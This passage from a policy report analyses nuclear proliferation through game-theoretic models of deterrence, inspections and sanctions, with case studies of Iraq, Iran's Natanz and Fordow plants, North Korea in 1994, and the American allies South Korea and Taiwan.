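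Coe's dissertation offers Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 as examples of a deterrer discovering a late-stage programme and attacking at once. Bas and Coe later classified both programmes as early, because neither state had finished a suitable reactor. On that reading, Israel attacked sooner than the model's deterrer would have. A reactor is safer to bomb before it contains fuel, and the model does not include that deadline.

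Deterrers also sometimes know about a programme and do nothing. According to an article published by the CIA, American policymakers decided, rightly or wrongly, that they had no strong means of stopping the programmes of North Korea, Israel, India and Pakistan once these were fully under way. This is consistent with the model if the consequences of attacking would have been too severe, but in that case better estimates would not have changed the decision.

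Policy may also influence the estimates. If governments already considering war tend to receive more alarming assessments, attacks will be correlated with short estimates of the time to a bomb even if the estimates did not cause the attacks.

### How good the estimates have been

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery believes that American estimates do follow policy. Koch reported in *Weapons grade* (2010) that Montgomery had examined American assessments of 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, and found that they had overestimated nine. In one of his examples, analysts declared in the early 2000s, as relations with North Korea worsened, that it had stepped up its work with a centrifuge programme. Montgomery considered the evidence thin. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper that also covers 16 states, concludes that overestimates were much more common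 than underestimates or correct estimates, and that policy was the main reason. Bas and Coe took most of their data on American estimates from a later study by Montgomery and Adam Mount.

Alex Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Cold War archives. In an article for Good Authority, he reports that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, and that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He considers the exaggerated claims about Iraq in 2003 a major exception.

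The two findings probably differ partly because the scholars count different things. Montgomery gives one verdict per country, and includes only countries thought to have sought the bomb. Bollfrass scores individual estimates. Suppose analysts assess ten states every year for ten years, and are always right about nine and always wrong about the tenth. They are right 90 per cent of the time, but if the tenth is the only state with a programme, every estimate they made of a real programme was wrong. A government facing a live programme should therefore not be very reassured by a high average.

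Judging a government's intentions is a separate task, which analysts seem able to learn. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) studied close to 200 American assessments of foreign governments' intentions, made between 1957 and 1966. Nearly 80 per cent of those he could test were correct. The assessments went from highly inaccurate to highly accurate over the period, which Miller attributes to analysts learning from their mistakes.

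Even analysts with the right general picture often get the date wrong. In 1969 British intelligence promised ministers six months' warning of an Indian test in the atmosphere, though it added that India could prepare a simple demonstration explosion in secret. No such warning came before India's test in 1974. American intelligence foresaw North Korea's later advances but misjudged their timing, according to WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea's Nuclear Strides*. In Bas and Coe's model, this kind of mistake corresponds to a wrong value of u or f. If f is really 10 per cent but the deterrer believes it is 20 per cent, then after ten silent periods the deterrer will estimate a 36 per cent chance that the programme is in the late stage, when the correct figure is 50 per cent.

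Inspections help with these estimates, even if they cover only declared sites. Bollfrass found that intelligence assessments tended to be better where IAEA inspection was stricter, because having inspectors present makes secret work harder to hide. He also found that large programmes, and those that relied heavily on imports, were harder to assess.

### Natanz and Fordow

Iran's two best-known enrichment plants were secret until outsiders exposed them. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, told reporters in Washington about a nuclear site under construction at Natanz. CSIS, an American think tank, dates public knowledge of Iran's large-scale programme to that year. IAEA inspectors first visited in February 2003. They found a pilot plant, where workers were installing centrifuges, and much larger underground halls still under construction.

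Bas and Coe's sources suggest that from 2003 to early 2005 the United States and Israel thought Iran was within four years of a bomb. In 2005 new information led American intelligence to change the expected date to 2010 or later. That information resembles the reassuring reports in the model, although it lowered the estimate of Iran's progress without settling what stage Iran had reached.

The second plant, Fordow, lies inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in a letter in September 2009. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had been watching it for years. They believed Iran had written only because it had learnt that the plant had been discovered. No nuclear material had yet entered the plant, and enrichment there began about two years later.

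Natanz and Fordow were both exposed before they had enriched any uranium, and Iran then opened them to inspectors. Analysts could then include in breakout estimates two plants that might have been used for a sneak-out. Routine safeguards found neither site. Exiles made Natanz public and foreign intelligence exposed Fordow, but neither discovery came from a regular method that would let anyone calculate the chance of finding a third site.

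The two cases cannot be used to estimate that chance either, because undiscovered plants do not appear in the record. The secrecy also did not prove what Iran intended. Iran argued that it had to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. The IAEA replied that Iran had agreed in 2003 to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them, and could not withdraw from that agreement on its own.

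## Interpreting a refusal to be inspected

A state that turns inspectors away may be hiding a bomb programme, hiding the lack of one from an enemy that would attack if it knew, or only protecting ordinary military secrets. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, notes that leaders can often prove their strength easily, as Bismarck did in 1887 by showing the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria. One reason leaders still keep quiet is that secrets help in battle, which may be part of why Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed sites since June 2025.

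A refusal is strong evidence of a programme only if innocent states seldom refuse. How often they refuse depends on how they expect others to respond to what inspectors would find.

### Hiding weakness

*How (and When) to Communicate with Enemies* (Sobel 1992) describes the problem. Suppose attacking a weak country is worth 4, attacking a strong one is worth −6, and half of all countries are strong. Attacking a country of unknown strength is worth −1 on average, so nobody attacks. Now suppose countries can prove how strong they are. Strong ones will, to deter attackers, so any country that offers no proof must be weak, and others attack it. Sobel concludes that the ability to disclose leads to full disclosure, that someone attacks under almost all circumstances, and that both sides would have been better off if neither could prove anything.

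On this reasoning, a state that refuses inspection reveals that it is weak. Yet armed states refuse inspection too. Baliga and Sjöström (2008) explain why in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, using a game in which the weak state can also try to build a weapon.

Their players are a big power, which already has advanced weapons, and a small suspect state, which does not. The suspect state decides in secret whether to invest in a weapon, and the investment may fail. It then admits or refuses inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally the big power attacks or holds back. Each side also has a secret that no inspector can check. The big power's leader may be a dove who never wants to attack, a hawk who always does, or an opportunist who attacks only if the suspect state is too weak to hit back. The suspect state is probably ordinary, but it may be reckless, meaning that it might pass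 weapons to terrorists. (Baliga and Sjöström call this type "crazy", though it pursues its own goals quite rationally.)

The following numbers are invented but satisfy the paper's assumptions. The big power's leader gets a payoff *a* from attacking an unarmed state, and *a* is equally likely to take any value between −3 and 7.

| | Suspect state has the weapon | Suspect state has no weapon |
|---|---|---|
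| Big power attacks | big power a − 9, suspect state −10 + 8 = −2 | big power a, suspect state −10 |
| Big power holds back | big power −2 if the state is ordinary, −12 if it is reckless; an ordinary suspect state gets 0 | both get 0 |

Investing lowers the suspect state's payoff by 2 and succeeds half the time. One state in ten is reckless and always invests. A leader who knows only that the state is armed expects to lose 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 3 by leaving it alone, and attacks only if a is above 6. So 10 per cent of leaders are hawks, 30 per cent are doves (a below 0) and 60 per cent are opportunists.

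Suppose first that everyone expects armed states to admit inspectors. An unarmed state then has a 70 per cent chance of being attacked, and an armed one 10 per cent. An ordinary state loses 7 on average if it doesn't invest and 5.6 if it does, so it always invests.

Suppose that nobody admits inspectors. The big power attacks if a is above 2, which happens half the time. An ordinary state loses 5 on average whether it invests or not, and in equilibrium it invests 68 per cent of the time.

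| | All armed states admit inspectors | Nobody admits inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary state invests | 100% | 68% |
| The suspect state has the weapon | 50% | 36% |
| The big power attacks if the state is unarmed | 70% | 50% |
| The big power attacks if the state is armed | 10% | 50% |
| Average loss to an ordinary state | 5.6 | 5 |

Doubt protects the unarmed state, so it has less need of a real weapon. But the doubt lasts only if the state sometimes builds one. If it never did, leaders would know that ordinary states were harmless, and opportunists would attack.

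An armed state could end the doubt by showing its weapon, but in the second equilibrium it does not, because the big power would take the display as a sign of recklessness. The big power loses 12 if it leaves a reckless state armed, so every leader in the example would attack. Baliga and Sjöström defend this suspicion by arguing that a reckless state values its weapon more in peacetime, so it has more to gain from a risky attempt to keep it.

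Both equilibria belong to the same game, with the same payoffs. In the first, a refusal proves that the state is unarmed. In the second, armed and unarmed states both refuse, so the big power learns nothing from a refusal. An analyst therefore can't work out what a refusal means from the two governments' interests alone, because the meaning also depends on what each government expects the other to infer from it.

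### When secrecy is better for the big power

Hawks and doves in the big power prefer the closed equilibrium, because inspectors' findings would not change what either does and both want the suspect state to be unarmed. Opportunists, who fall between them, want the information. For example, a leader with a = 2 has an average payoff of −0.5 when armed states open up and −1.2 when no state does.

The cost of building decides which side of this argument carries more weight. With the other numbers fixed, there are four cases.

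| Cost of investing | Effect of secrecy |
|---|---|
| below 1.6 | ordinary states always invest, so secrecy prevents nothing |
| 1.6 to 2.36 | fewer states invest, but some opportunists would still prefer inspections |
| 2.36 to 2.5 | so many fewer invest that every leader prefers secrecy |
| 2.5 or more | ordinary states can be deterred from investing even when inspected, so secrecy has no benefit for the big power |

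The range in which every leader prefers secrecy is narrow here, though other numbers would widen it. In the last case, the usual argument for inspections is right.

Leaders can also speak before the suspect state decides whether to invest. In a third equilibrium, leaders with a between 0.57 and 3.43 demand inspections and all the others sound conciliatory. An ordinary state that hears the demand always invests, because it now expects an opportunist to learn the truth. States that hear the demand have the weapon 50 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent after a conciliatory message. Tough talk therefore goes with more arming, but it isn't a mistake, because these leaders accept a higher risk of a weapon in exchange for knowing whether there is one. Hawks are among the leaders who sound conciliatory, and half of that group goes on to attack.

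### When the other side fears the weapon itself

In this game, an unarmed state cannot avoid an attack by accepting inspection. Any leader who would attack without knowing whether it is armed would also attack if inspectors showed that it was unarmed. The only mistaken attacks are on armed states, by opportunists who would have held back had they known that the state was armed.

The deterrer in the rest of this report has the opposite preference and wants to attack only if there is a programme. Baliga and Sjöström mention such a leader, a "tough dove", as a complication. Jelnov and colleagues build their whole model around such a deterrer. In their model, the suspect state can open its facilities, but doing so would harm it politically to a degree that only it knows.

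In one of their examples, the state gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a bomb and escapes attack, and 0 if it builds one and the deterrer attacks. Without a bomb, it gets 0.15 in peace and 0.1 after an attack. Nine states in ten find opening up to inspection so humiliating that they would rather be attacked. For the tenth, opening up lowers its payoff by only 0.015. The deterrer's intelligence is right 80 per cent of the time.

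In equilibrium, the deterrer attacks whenever its intelligence reports a bomb, and 37.5 per cent of the time when it reports none. An innocent state that refuses inspection therefore faces a 50 per cent risk of attack and has an average payoff of 0.125. One state in ten gets 0.135 by accepting inspection, so it accepts. The others refuse, and 82 per cent of them build a bomb. Out of 1,000 states, about 900 refuse and the deterrer attacks about 730. Roughly 80 of the states attacked have no bomb, and about 50 of those are attacked even though the intelligence correctly reported none.

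If the intelligence is right 95 per cent of the time, the deterrer never attacks without a report of a bomb. An innocent state's risk of being attacked if it refuses inspection drops to about 4 per cent, and even the state that inspection would harm little politically no longer opens up. Every state refuses, but only 6 per cent have a bomb. A refusal is therefore much weaker evidence against a state that knows the deterrer has good intelligence.

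In *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, Benson and Wen (2012) ask how often doubt about whether a state has armed works better than inspection. They compare two games that differ only in whether the deterrer can see that the state has armed. In both, some states badly want the weapon and the rest want it only as protection against attack. The deterrer may attack, do nothing or pay the state to disarm.

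Suppose one state in five badly wants the weapon. The deterrer loses 0.6 if it leaves such a state armed, 0.5 if it pays the state to disarm, 0.4 if it attacks an armed state and 0.1 if it attacks an unarmed one. Without inspections, it loses 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 on average by doing nothing and 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16 by attacking, so it does nothing and the determined states get their weapons. With inspections, it can see which states have armed and would attack them, since it loses less that way than by paying them or leaving them armed. A state that would be worse off armed and attacked than unarmed therefore does not build the weapon, and there is no war.

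Deterrence by doubt beats inspections for everyone only if the state would gain from a war fought with the weapon, even after paying for it, and would gain still more from having the weapon in peacetime. In that case, the visible threat no longer deters the state. Benson and Wen think few countries fit this description, and suggest India before its 1998 tests as one that might. In their model, doubt makes war less likely in only one of six regions of possible payoffs, though this is not a one-in-six chance because the regions are not equally common in the world. They also find that the deterrer is at least as willing to pay a state under inspection, because it knows the weapon it is buying is real, so a state can't get larger bribes by keeping the deterrer in doubt.

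Benson and Wen's results differ from Baliga and Sjöström's largely because no deterrer in Benson and Wen's games wants to attack a state it knows to be unarmed. Proving weakness is therefore safe in their games but dangerous in Baliga and Sjöström's model. To interpret a real refusal, an analyst needs to know whether the state is worried about enemies that would attack if they knew it was unarmed, enemies that would not, or, as in Iraq's case, both.

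### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Iraq had chemical and other unconventional weapons in the early 1990s and none by the end of the decade. Baliga and Sjöström recount that when Saddam Hussein told his inner circle the weapons were gone, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought that would encourage his enemies to attack. His top military leaders learned the truth only months before the war. According to Benson and Wen, one of his generals coined the phrase "deterrence by doubt" for this policy, and Saddam and his deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, both confirmed that he wanted to deter Iran and a Shiite uprising at home.

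In the models' terms, Iran and the rebels were opportunists, who might attack if they knew that Iraq was weak. The United States was a deterrer, which might attack if it thought that Iraq was arming. Saddam could not show the United States that he wasn't arming without also showing Iran and the rebels that he was weak. Chemical shells were enough to frighten the rebels, whereas Washington worried most about the prospect of a nuclear bomb.

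The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer offers a less tidy explanation in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), arguing that from 1991 onwards, both admitting more about past weapons and continuing to deny them made other states less likely to lift sanctions on Iraq. Subordinates did not reliably do what the leadership wanted, and Braut-Hegghammer found in Iraqi sources that officials argued over what to disclose. If this is right, some of what other states saw as calculated evasion was confusion. The two explanations can both be partly true, and a defeated leader has reason to describe confusion as strategy.

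In September 2002 Saddam agreed to readmit UN inspectors after an absence of nearly four years, and they returned before the end of the year. By the time of the war, American officials therefore had to interpret grudging cooperation rather than outright refusal. They assumed that Saddam knew an invasion was coming, so his failure to cooperate fully made them surer that he had something to hide. But Jelnov and colleagues cite strong evidence that he doubted, even at the last moment, that the United States would invade.

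That mistake matters a good deal to the inference. Suppose Washington initially put the chance of guilt at 50 per cent, and that a guilty state holds back from full cooperation 90 per cent of the time. If an innocent state that expects invasion holds back only 30 per cent of the time, seeing a state hold back raises the estimate to 75 per cent. If an innocent state that expects no invasion holds back 80 per cent of the time, the estimate rises only to 53 per cent.

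By mid-February 2003 there were 100,000 American troops in Kuwait, and Iraq's behaviour changed. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, later wrote that his Iraqi counterparts became "almost frantic in submitting material" and that they had not denied him access. The invasion began on 20 March. It soon became evident that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and no active ties to al-Qaeda (Helfont 2023, *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*).

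### Bias or a reasonable gamble

In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), the political scientist David Lake argues that the bargaining theory of war only partly explains the Iraq War. He accepts that Iraq could not credibly promise to stay disarmed, but argues that the Bush administration's prior belief that Saddam was uniquely evil made this problem impossible to solve. He also argues that both governments deluded themselves. Washington did not account for the cost of governing Iraq after the war, and Saddam misjudged American resolve while sending mixed signals to several audiences. Lake concludes that scholars need a theory of war that includes such errors.

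Debs and Monteiro answer that the war makes sense without them. They argue that the attacks of 11 September 2001 made American leaders more afraid of an Iraqi bomb and less confident that they would detect one in time. War with Iraq seemed a small burden by comparison. In the report's terms, G rose, p fell, and C was already low. Lake had objected that states always have secrets and struggle to make binding promises, so these problems cannot explain why the United States invaded Iraq and not North Korea. Debs and Monteiro reply that these problems vary in severity. North Korea could do terrible damage to American allies with conventional weapons, and a North Korean bomb would change less, because the United States already had few options against the country.

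Lake also objected that nearly everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq had a programme, so uncertainty cannot have caused the war. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, argue that officials were not certain that Saddam was arming, but could not rule it out and could not be sure of detecting a later attempt. They accept that the administration was biased and demanded an exceptionally high standard of proof that Iraq had no weapons. But they argue that the war could have happened without these errors, and point to its broad support in American politics.

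The political scientist William Spaniel thinks Iraq's behaviour in its last weeks of peace refutes Debs and Monteiro. If ignorance caused the war, Washington should have negotiated once Saddam opened up, but it ignored him. They respond that Blix wrote this favourable account afterwards, whereas his reports to the UN stayed ambiguous until the war began. They add that fear of missing a *future* programme might have been enough for war even if Washington had known there was none in March 2003. This is consistent with their long game, but it makes their explanation harder to test, because in that case no inspection result could have kept the peace.

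The argument would be easier to settle if we knew how sure officials were in private before the inspectors returned, and how good they thought the inspectors were. In the running example, the deterrer attacks if it puts the chance of a programme above 56 per cent.

| Belief before inspections | Chance that inspectors would find a programme | Belief after they find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 67% |
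| 80% | 80% | 44% |
| 95% | 80% | 79% |

A reasonable government could attack after fruitless inspections in the first and third rows but not the second. Records showing that officials lowered their estimates as the inspectors reported, but not by enough to rule out an attack, would support Debs and Monteiro's theory. If officials never changed their estimates, or dismissed the inspectors without considering what they could have found, Lake's account would fit better. The third row does not explain where the 95 per cent came from. Debs and Monteiro's theory takes starting beliefs as given, and they say it cannot explain why the administration feared an Iraqi bomb so much.

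The expected cost of the war is a second test. If officials in the running example had put C at 0.4 instead of 0.2, the cost would have exceeded the 0.36 at stake and they would not have attacked even with proof. So it matters whether they left out the cost of the occupation because the best available forecasts were optimistic or because they preferred not to look into it. The second reason would strongly support Lake.

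It is also possible that weapons were not the main reason for the invasion. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides twenty years of scholarship into a security school, which holds that the administration acted against the combined threat of weapons and terrorism, and a hegemony school, which holds that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If Washington would have invaded even an Iraq it knew to be permanently disarmed, Debs and Monteiro's argument would be wrong, and so would much of Lake's. In that case, opening up earlier would not have saved Saddam, because the United States would have attacked whatever the inspectors found.

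## Choosing a punishment that will be carried out

When inspectors or spies expose a nuclear programme, other governments still have to decide how to respond. In 1961, when diplomats were arguing about how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé published an article called "After Detection—What?" He argued that even a very high chance of detection would not deter a state that expected to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the response, as Roberts (2001) recalls in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

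In the inspection game, a state gained 10 by cheating unnoticed and lost 30 when inspectors caught it, so a 25 per cent chance of detection was enough to deter it. That assumed detection always led to punishment. If other governments punish only some of the violations they learn about, and the state keeps its gain when they do nothing, the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that they punish a detected violation must reach 25 per cent to deter cheating.

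| Chance of detection | Chance of a response | Chance of punishment | The state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 18% | cheats |
| 99% | 20% | 20% | cheats |
| 90% | 30% | 27% | complies |
| 40% | 70% | 28% | complies |

If governments respond only 20 per cent of the time, even perfect detection will not deter this state.

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for RAND, Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly, and he thought economic sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones. The injured country could also restore the military balance that would have existed without the treaty, for example by resuming its own tests. But if the cheat loses only its head start, its loss in the inspection game is zero, so only certain detection would deter it. Iklé described the cheat's outlook as "heads you lose, tails we're even".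 The study therefore also considers measures that go further. A large military build-up could leave the cheat worse off than if it had complied, but the injured country would have to pay for it and risk a faster arms race, so the cheat may doubt that it will happen.

### What a threat needs

The political scientist Nicholas Miller sets out three conditions for deterring a nuclear programme with sanctions in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), and they also apply to other threats. The punishment must harm the state more than the bomb would benefit it, the threat must be credible, and the state must be able to avoid the punishment by complying.

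Governments often overlook the need for this assurance. In the running example, the bomb is worth G − k = 0.26 to the suspect state. Suppose sanctions would reduce its payoff by 0.5, and it expects them with a probability of 80 per cent if it builds and 10 per cent if it does not. Complying reduces its expected loss from sanctions by 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, which is more than 0.26, so it complies. If it expects sanctions with a probability of 50 per cent even without a programme, complying reduces the expected loss by only 0.15, and it builds. If sanctions were then made certain for a state that builds, the reduction would be 0.25, which is still slightly too small.

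Steps that make a threat more believable can also weaken the assurance that the punishment will end if the target complies. A government that has passed laws to make sanctions automatic, and spent years persuading its allies to join in, will find it hard to lift them. Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) calls this problem the assurance dilemma.

Miller's commentary for CNAS argues that the United States has badly damaged the credibility of its assurances. Iraq remained under sanctions after it dismantled its weapons programmes. Muammar Qaddafi gave up Libya's programme in 2003, and eight years later a NATO air campaign helped overthrow him. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran and reimposed sanctions, although Iran was complying. It is harder to show that these events changed any government's decision to build. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep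 their weapons, but they would have wanted a justification whatever had happened there.

### Force after a long war

A threat of force is credible while G exceeds C. In *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, Spaniel (2019) finds, as Debs and Monteiro do, that a credible threat deters any programme the deterrer can see. But the cost of war, C, can change. Spaniel's *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War* (2019) examines a deterrer that cannot credibly threaten war now but will be able to later. Suppose the deterrer in the running example has just fought a major war, so C is 0.5 in this round and will return to 0.2 in the next. Since G is 0.36, the deterrer would not attack now but would attack a programme that started next round. This round is therefore the suspect state's one chance to build, and building is worth 0.26 to it.

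The deterrer would like to offer the state a larger share of the pie in return for not building, but it can't offer enough. From the next round on, it can threaten war again and has no reason to keep giving the state more. The most it can credibly offer is all of this round's pie, which is worth only 0.08 more to the suspect state than its usual share, so the state builds.

The deterrer's expected recovery makes a deal impossible. If the cost of war were going to stay at 0.5 permanently, the two states could agree to split the pie equally in every round. That would be worth 0.5 to each of them, whereas a bomb would leave the suspect state with 0.46 and the deterrer with 0.44. The deterrer would have a reason to keep sharing, because the suspect state could build a bomb as soon as the sharing stopped.

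This is Spaniel's explanation for the Soviet bomb. The American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. Spy planes could not yet photograph Soviet plants, so a limited raid was not possible, and stopping the programme would have meant a full war. Britain was no more willing to fight. In 1945 Winston Churchill commissioned a plan for a surprise attack on Soviet forces, but his advisers dropped it as infeasible. Stalin expected American pressure to increase over time, and the Soviet Union put about one in 400 of its people to work on the bomb, despite the devastation it had just suffered.

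The war-exhaustion model explains Stalin's hurry better than his wish for a bomb, because he had already started a small programme during the war. The physical damage from a war with the Soviet Union was probably rising in the late 1940s as the Soviet Union recovered, so the model works only if Americans were becoming more willing to bear it. They did accept a serious risk of war over Cuba in 1962, but that is weak evidence about what Stalin expected in 1946. Bas and Coe's suggestion that Washington thought it had until about 1953 is compatible with Spaniel's account, since a war-weary government that thinks it has time will naturally wait.

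The United States also considered attacking China's programme before the Chinese test of 1964. In that case G was probably too small, because a Chinese bomb seemed unlikely to threaten major American interests.

### North Korea in June 1994

In May 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon without letting IAEA inspectors make the measurements that would have shown how much plutonium it had already produced. The fuel contained enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs. The American defence secretary, William Perry, had a plan to destroy the site from the air, and his staff expected the raid itself to succeed.

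They worried about what North Korea would do next. Seoul is about 50 km from the border, within range of North Korean artillery. American commanders estimated that 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers would be killed or wounded in the first three months of a full war, not counting civilians. Perry did not recommend the strike to President Clinton.

Suppose that a raid alone would reduce the deterrer's payoff by 0.05, that a full war would reduce it by a further 0.6, and that G is 0.36. The raid is then worthwhile only if the chance of it leading to a full war is below 52 per cent. A state can therefore protect its programme by persuading the deterrer that it will probably retaliate, even if the state would lose the resulting war.

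North Korea's threat to retaliate was also hard to believe, because losing a reactor is better than losing a war. But if its leaders had believed a raid was the start of an invasion, they would have had little to lose by fighting. To make a limited strike safe, Washington would have had to convince them that it would stop at Yongbyon. Yet it was also preparing to send more troops to South Korea. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev argues that such military measures can make a threat credible because they are costly and improve a state's chances in a war. But a state planning an invasion would take the same measures.

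Washington decided to seek UN sanctions, which North Korea said it would regard as an act of war. On 16 June, while Clinton and his advisers were discussing reinforcements, former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, was willing to freeze the programme. The two governments signed an agreement in October. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci thought that sanctions were instrumental in North Korea's decisions. If so, the threat of UN sanctions worked before the UN imposed any, although Kim also had the prospect of a deal. NIPP's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) lists the 1994 agreement among those that North Korea later violated.

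### Why sanctions look worse than they are

A threat of sanctions is easier to believe than a threat of war because imposing sanctions harms the deterrer much less than fighting would. But their record looks poor. Matthew Fuhrmann, in a set of reviews of Miller's later book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), notes that American sanctions stopped only 3 of 22 nuclear programmes that were already under way. The failures include sanctions on South Africa from 1975 to 1982 and on North Korea since 2002.

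Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that such figures hide the main effect of sanctions. A government that expects sanctions and would suffer badly from them does not start a programme, so nobody imposes sanctions on it. The governments that go ahead are mostly those with little to lose. This is a selection effect, in which the cases we can observe differ systematically from the ones we can't. Game Theory 101's *Selection Problems* concludes that we cannot judge how well sanctions work by looking only at the ones imposed.

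Suppose 100 states want the bomb, and all would build it if nobody threatened them. Sixty depend heavily on the United States and the other 40 do not. Six of the dependent states start programmes because they do not believe the American threat of sanctions, then give up when the United States imposes them.

| | Dependent states | Other states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want the bomb | 60 | 40 | 100 |
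| Start a programme despite the threat | 6 | 40 | 46 |
| Stop when sanctions arrive | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Carry on | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Sanctions have stopped only 6 of the 46 programmes, or 13 per cent, but the policy as a whole has kept 60 of the 100 states from getting the bomb, because the threat of sanctions deterred 54 from starting a programme. If the six states that gave up under sanctions had believed the threat, they would not have started either. Sanctions would then have stopped none of the remaining 40 programmes, and the number of states with the bomb would have been the same.

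Now suppose the threat deters nobody, so all 100 states start programmes, and sanctions then stop 13 of them. The success rate is again 13 per cent, but 87 states carry on. A low success rate is therefore consistent with both a very effective policy and a nearly useless one. To tell them apart, we need to know how many states would have started a programme without the threat.

Miller tries to estimate the effect of threatened sanctions by comparing countries over time. His article uses a global sample from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset on American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The United States began to make the threat credible in the second half of the 1970s, when Congress passed laws requiring penalties for states that took certain steps towards the bomb. Miller finds that the states most dependent on the United States then became less likely to seek the bomb, as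 they should have if the threat matters. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen states started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. Those two, Iran and Iraq, depended very little on the United States. Miller's (2014) doctoral thesis attributes most of the decline to the threat of sanctions.

Many dependent states had American protection, which may also have reduced their need for a bomb. But protection alone does not explain the change, because several of them started programmes before the late 1970s despite having it. A more serious difficulty is that other things changed at about the same time. Fuhrmann notes in the same set of reviews that the NPT came into force in 1970, too close to Miller's dividing line for the statistics to easily separate the treaty's effect from that of sanctions. Miller accounts for whether each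 country had joined the treaty, but it may also have influenced countries outside it. Julia Macdonald adds that supplier countries were tightening controls on nuclear exports in the same period. Only a few dozen states have ever sought the bomb, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to sanctions, but the difference between dependent and independent states is good evidence that sanctions had some effect.

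Sanctions can also stop a programme already under way if its government underestimated the sanctions it would face. South Korea and Taiwan both began their programmes before Congress acted and did not expect to be punished. According to Fuhrmann's account of the book, Iran and Iraq backed down, at least for a time, because they faced broader sanctions than they had expected.

Pakistan also started before the American laws, but it finished its bomb. Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* gives two reasons. When Washington imposed sanctions in the late 1970s, Pakistan received little from the United States and so had little to lose. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, it came to depend on American aid, but Washington needed its help against the Soviet army and waived the sanctions. The only credible threat left was to cut off aid if Pakistan tested a weapon, which gave it a reason not to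 test but little reason to stop building. The United States cut off aid in 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, but by then it was too late to stop the programme. Congress had tried to bind future presidents by law, but it had also left them a way to avoid imposing the penalties.

### Threatening to abandon an ally

Losing American protection may be worse for an ally that relies on it than any trade sanction. In 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea, roughly a third of its force there. President Park Chung Hee began a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned his government that going ahead would put the whole relationship at risk, including military support and help with nuclear power. South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976.

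Taiwan took longer to give up its programme, which it began after China's 1964 test. It ran a Canadian-supplied research reactor that could produce plutonium. In 1976, under American pressure, it promised not to reprocess fuel. Washington suspected that the work was continuing and made further demands in 1977. Taiwan risked losing its supply of nuclear fuel and damaging its wider ties to the United States, so it gave way, but it secretly resumed the work in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been spying for the CIA, fled to the United States, and Washington made Taiwan shut down the reactor. The American threat stopped the programme twice, but the second time only because the CIA had a spy inside it.

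Suppose American protection raises an ally's share of the pie from 0.2 to 0.5. A bomb would take five rounds to build and cost 0.1. Once armed, the ally would get 0.6 without protection or 0.7 with it. With the usual discounting, the first five rounds make up 41 per cent of the total value, which gives these payoffs.

| | Protection continues | Protection ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ally stays unarmed | 0.50 | 0.20 |
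| Ally builds | 0.52 | 0.34 |

In each column, building is better. The ally stays unarmed only if its choice determines which column it ends up in, so that it compares 0.5 with 0.34. A threat to leave if the ally builds will therefore fail without a believable promise to stay if it does not. If the ally thinks there is more than a 55 per cent chance that the Americans will leave anyway, it builds despite the threat. (These figures leave out the risk that an enemy attacks after the Americans leave and before the bomb is ready, which would make the threat stronger.)

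In the 1970s, South Korea and Taiwan both had reason to doubt the American promise to protect them. Jimmy Carter took office in 1977 intending to withdraw American ground troops from South Korea, and the United States broke off formal relations with Taiwan in 1979. Washington's visible willingness to leave also made it easier to believe its threats to withdraw protection if either government pursued nuclear weapons. Both governments presumably still thought they had enough protection left to lose for the threats to matter.

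The United States would also lose something by abandoning an ally, and would have less to gain once the ally had its bomb. Bell et al. (2023) list West Germany and Sweden among the allies and friends that Washington coerced or persuaded out of nuclear programmes, but also list deals to keep the arsenals of Israel, South Africa and Pakistan hidden. A government considering the bomb today can take some encouragement from these deals. *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?* (Highsmith, 2023) notes that the United States has not had to sanction a partner's government for seeking nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998. The threat of sanctions has therefore not been clearly tried for a quarter of a century, and American partners facing growing dangers have meanwhile begun to discuss the bomb more openly.

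### Leaving the cost to others

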